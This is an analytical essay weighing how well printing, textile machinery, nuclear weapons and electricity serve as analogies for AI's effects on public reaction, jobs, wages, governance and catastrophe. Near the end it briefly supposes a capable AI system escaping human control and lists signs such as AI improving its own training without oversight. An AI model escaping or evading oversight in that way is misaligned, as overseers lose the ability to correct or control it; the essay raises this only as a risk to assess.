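Filippo de Strata was a monk and scribe on the Venetian island of Murano. In 1473 or 1474, a few years after the first press opened in Venice, he asked the city's ruler, Doge Nicolò Marcello, to suppress printing, but the Doge ignored him. History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing* gives his appeal in English. As a monk, he complained that printers were corrupting the young with cheap love poetry, and that a girl could now read Ovid "to learn sinfulness". He also had a scribe's complaint, that printers had driven him from his home while "a true writer dies of hunger".

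Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* finds both complaints again in the reaction to AI. Teachers worry that chatbots will stop students thinking, and illustrators worry about their income. But Delloso (2015), in *Litre de stampa son caliginose*, argues that de Strata was the first member of the Church to react badly to printing, which its leading figures had at first welcomed. An Italian bishop called printing a "holy art" in 1468. This early welcome is hard to reconcile with the idea that every new technology starts with a panic.

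De Strata was right about several things, including that printers were filling the city with faulty texts. Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing* describes a wildly inaccurate edition of Ovid that was published in Bologna two years before his appeal. Because it was the first edition, readers treasured it and neglected a much better one that appeared in Rome a few months later. He was less right about scribes, who were still in demand decades afterwards. One of them, Zacharias Callierges, gave up copying to become a printer, then went back to copying when the press failed.

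He also feared that ordinary people with cheap Bibles would begin to interpret scripture for themselves. Within fifty years many of them were doing so, and Martin Luther, who began the Protestant Reformation in 1517, called printing God's "highest and ultimate gift of grace". Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Printers might have chosen cities that were already open to new ideas, so Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg invented his press. As *What is an Incunabulum?* explains, that distance should affect whether a city had a press but should not otherwise be connected with the Reformation. It is hard to be sure of the second point, since the Reformation also began in Germany.

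Religious division led to more than a century of wars, including the Thirty Years' War, which killed millions. Kings and princes had other reasons to fight, but printed pamphlets helped create the sides they fought for.

Printing also spread the persecution of witches. In the 1480s the friar Heinrich Kramer published *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual that told magistrates how to investigate, interrogate and convict suspected witches. People had believed in witches for centuries, but the idea that witches conspired with the devil was newer and had mostly stayed among theologians and inquisitors until then. Printers produced 14 editions of the manual by 1520, and cities in Central Europe were more likely to start holding witch trials once such manuals had been printed nearby or neighbouring cities had begun holding trials. Between 1450 and 1750, Europeans executed about 45,000 people for witchcraft.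 Bad harvests, religious conflict and weak governments also contributed, so nobody can say how many of these people would have lived without printing.

The same presses also helped science. Scribes who copied a table of planetary positions added new mistakes to the old ones, whereas copies from a single print run were nearly identical. Astronomers in different cities could compare the same figures, report errors and expect a corrected edition. This was a large part of the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's 1979 argument that printing prepared the way for modern science.

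All these outcomes came about because printing made copying cheap, so people could spread a text widely without much help from the institutions that had controlled books. This helped Kramer as much as Copernicus. AI has a related effect. The internet had already made copying almost free, and AI makes it cheap to compose a text, or to write a different one for every reader. We should therefore expect good and bad uses to grow together, as they did with printing, and some of the most important ones to surprise people.

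The history of printing offers less reassurance about AI than optimists want. Most people today are glad that Gutenberg succeeded, but printing also spread Heinrich Kramer's witch-hunting manual, and some of its readers burned people as witches. Printing is also a poor guide to how quickly AI will change society, because Luther's protest came more than sixty years after Gutenberg set up his press, and somebody had to build a press in each new town. Nor can printing show whether people will keep control of AI agents, because people always chose what the presses printed.

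### The Luddites and Engels' pause

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machinery in the English Midlands and North in the 1810s. They took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, had smashed two knitting frames in 1779. Early in 1812, men with pistols and hammers entered the house of George Ball, a knitter near Nottingham, hit him and broke five frames. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Lord Byron used his first speech in the House of Lords to argue that only "absolute want" could have driven the workers to break machines, but few members agreed.

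The word "Luddite" now means someone who stupidly opposes progress, which is unfair to the original Luddites. As Transformer explains, they were mostly skilled men, many of whom had served seven-year apprenticeships. An English clergyman had invented the stocking frame in 1589, so the machine was not new. The Nottingham knitters objected mainly to employers who used wide frames to make shoddy stockings and hired untrained workers to run them. Active Luddites never numbered more than a few thousand, in an industry that employed up to a million people.

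The government defeated them, but that doesn't show that they had misjudged their prospects. Most of Britain's handloom weavers disappeared within a generation, and even workers who kept their jobs waited a long time for a share of the gains. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named this wait after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent, with no growth at all from 1800 to 1830. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

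Allen thinks that the new technology itself caused the pause. Machines made capital more profitable, so the share of national income that went to profits rose from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60 per cent to around half. The owners saved part of their profits and invested it. In Allen's model, the country's stock of capital changes each year according to

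capital this year = capital last year + investment − wear and tear

and investment depends on the income of people who own property. High profits therefore paid for more machines and factories. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and after that wages rose in step with output.

Other economic historians disagree. Gregory Clark believes that workers did better than owners throughout, although Allen finds his figures unconvincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that what workers could buy grew more slowly than what they produced, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Wages roughly kept up with productivity when measured against the price of the goods workers made, but the goods they had to buy became more expensive by comparison. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding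 productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, suggests that slow wage growth was a fairly good result given the surge in Britain's population, because so many extra workers and mouths to feed could have pushed wages down.

The comparison with AI depends on which explanation is right, because Bartha's test requires us to know what caused the old outcome. If Allen is right, AI could cause another pause, with most of the early gains going to the people who own the chips and models. If population growth was the main cause, rich countries have less to fear, since their populations are growing slowly. But an AI system that can do a person's job is in some ways an extra worker, and companies can copy it much faster than Britain's population grew.

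### Why machines created work

Employment in a trade depends on how much it produces and how much labour each unit takes. The economist James Bessen has calculated that during the nineteenth century, machines removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth in the United States. The number of weavers there still grew. With each yard taking only 2 per cent of the old labour, the mills had to sell fifty times as much cloth to employ the same number of people. They sold more than that because cloth became much cheaper and the population grew.

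Families who spent less on cloth could also buy more of other things, and other people found work providing them. Some made the machines, and later generations worked as clerks, teachers and nurses. All of these jobs depended on tasks that the machines could not do. A power loom could not repair a broken thread, so a mill needed someone to watch it, and it could not keep accounts or teach a child to read. If the looms had done all of the work, selling fifty times as much cloth would have created no weaving jobs.

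Demand for horses fell sharply once machines took over their remaining tasks. The first railways had increased demand, because a train could carry goods between cities but not to a customer's door. Then lorries and tractors took over the short journeys and the farm work. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses to warn about computers. People have done much better than horses so far because they can learn far more kinds of work, but this helps only while there is other work for them to learn.

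Economists reasonably reply that people could find work even if machines were better at everything. As long as there aren't enough machines to do every job, it makes sense to use them where their advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. A lawyer still gains by employing a secretary who types more slowly than she does. But that work might not pay a decent wage. If a company can rent an AI system that does the secretary's job for fifty pence an hour, it has no reason to pay a person much more.

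AI can now do some of the analysis and writing that displaced workers once moved to, but robots still can't do much of what a plumber or a nurse does. The history of textile machinery suggests that new work will appear as long as AI can do only part of what people do, but it doesn't support that conclusion for AI that can do nearly everything.

The politics have changed as well. Most weavers could not vote, and in 1809 Parliament repealed old laws that protected skilled wool workers. AI threatens lawyers, doctors, accountants and journalists, who vote, write laws, run professional bodies and shape the news. The Transformer article still predicts that their opposition will fail, because the public will prefer cheaper legal advice to well-paid junior lawyers, just as it preferred cheap cloth. That prediction depends on winners far outnumbering losers, as they did in 1812, so it would not hold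 if AI threatened most people's jobs within a few years. The article does acknowledge that opposition would be greater if AI proved more transformative.

### Nuclear weapons and the Baruch Plan

People who worry about catastrophe usually compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, the first serious attempt to put the atomic bomb under international control.

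The American financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the system was running, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and would not give up its veto.

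Researchers blame the plan's failure on several causes, including the beginning of the Cold War, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. This lesson applies well to AI because it doesn't depend on anything specific to uranium. If the United States proposed to freeze AI development while American companies were ahead, China would have much the same reason to refuse. Boudreaux and colleagues add that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each could destroy the other. Governments may likewise agree about AI only when each thinks its own systems endanger it.

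Soviet spies obtained plans for the atomic bomb from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it, despite its wartime security. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that an AI project shouldn't count on a long lead over its rivals, and so shouldn't leave its safety research until the end. This comparison is sound too, because AI companies also have the valuable secrets, large staffs and determined rivals that were enough to cause the leaks at Los Alamos.

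Proposals to copy nuclear institutions for AI rest on a weaker comparison. The International Atomic Energy Agency can check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons because uranium and plutonium are physical, scarce and radioactive, so inspectors can weigh them and detect traces. Some researchers want to track the advanced chips used to train AI instead, since these are also physical and few companies can make them. But chips don't give off radiation, and a thief can copy a trained model without taking the original, which isn't possible with a bomb.

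Governments built the first nuclear bombs and kept them, while private companies build the leading AI models and sell access to millions of customers. AI also changes faster than governments negotiate treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, but the physics of the bomb did not change while diplomats negotiated. Hiroshima had also shown everyone how dangerous the bomb was, whereas governments and experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

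Some strategists have tried to adapt nuclear deterrence to AI. The idea of mutual assured destruction is that neither side will launch a nuclear attack if the other could still destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose a version in which the threat of sabotage by rivals deters each power from racing to build superintelligence. But a country can only sabotage a project it detects in time. Radar can detect a missile, but a rival might not notice that a laboratory has found a much better way to train its models. Unless that problem is solved, countries can't rely on the threat of sabotage the way nuclear powers rely on the threat of retaliation.

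Hatz argues that such differences don't make the comparison useless, because researchers also use it for purposes that need less similarity. They take concepts such as deterrence from it, learn from policies that failed, and use it to make bold proposals easier to discuss, since serious people once considered handing the bomb to the United Nations. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, similarly distinguishes conceptual analogies from predictive ones. A strategist can safely borrow the word "deterrence" to ask a question about AI, but needs evidence that the causes of deterrence are present to predict that it will work.

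### Whether every transition became governable

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) likens AI to nuclear weapons in its risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work, and to personal computers, the internet and smartphones in how it spreads. It also claims that past disruptive changes "eventually became governable" as people created new norms and institutions. Its evidence is a list of seven events: the invention of writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet.

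Makrehchi's account uses the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops, animals and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, as an example of a change that states and markets absorbed. It is a strange example. European states and markets did absorb the change, but disease, war and forced labour killed most of the people already living in the Americas, perhaps nine in ten, and the Aztec and Inca empires ceased to exist because their rulers could not govern it. It looks governable to us because we judge it by the societies that survived, which is survivorship bias.

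The word "eventually" is also a problem because it sets no deadline. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, Venice left printing almost uncontrolled until 1515, about 46 years after the first press arrived, and even then its officials cared mainly about the quality of the texts. Other rulers tried censorship earlier and more harshly but did not prevent the Reformation or the wars that followed. If a society can go through a century of religious war and still count as having governed the printing press, almost nothing short of the end of civilisation would refute the claim.

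The record on nuclear weapons is better, because nobody has used one in war since 1945. Treaties and deterrence reduced the danger, but luck also helped, and at least once the outcome depended on one man's guess. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. He was right, but he later said he had not been sure.

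Even if Makrehchi describes the seven events correctly, they are weak evidence about a highly capable AI system that escaped human control, because such a system might leave people no second chance.

Makrehchi partly accepts this, arguing that AI's typical effects are governable but its worst ones may be unlike anything before. The paper also suggests five signs that AI is breaking with the past: simple trends stop predicting its performance; it substantially improves its own training without human oversight; harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it; computing power, energy and data no longer limit it; and it overwhelms labour markets, schools and courts within months instead of letting them adapt over years.

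These signs are more useful than the list of events because people can look for them in AI itself. METR's findings at Anthropic do not meet the second sign, since people still direct the research that AI is speeding up. The fourth is also some way off, as companies still compete for chips and electricity. The third is harder to judge when companies decide what to report.

### What each comparison can inform

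Electricity is included with the other three because it is the main example of slow change, though it is a better guide to how fast AI will change hospitals and banks than to how fast it will change AI companies that use their own models for research. It is little help in judging whether people can control AI, because a dynamo has no goals. Only nuclear weapons are relevant to extinction. They show that people can build something that might cause a catastrophe on that scale, but they can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to cause one.

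| Technology | Public reaction | Jobs | Speed of change | Control | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Yes: praise as well as alarm | A little: scribes kept working for decades | No: presses spread town by town | Partly: rulers struggled to stop copies spreading | No |
| Textile machinery | Yes: skilled workers resisted a threat to their living | Yes, while people can do tasks that machines can't | Partly: wages may lag behind output | No | No |
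| Nuclear weapons | Partly: people fear catastrophes they can't control | No | No: governments controlled the pace | Yes for rivalry between states, less for inspection | Partly: a possibility, not a probability |
| Electricity | A little | Partly: firms reorganised work and retrained staff | Yes for ordinary firms, less for AI companies | No | No |
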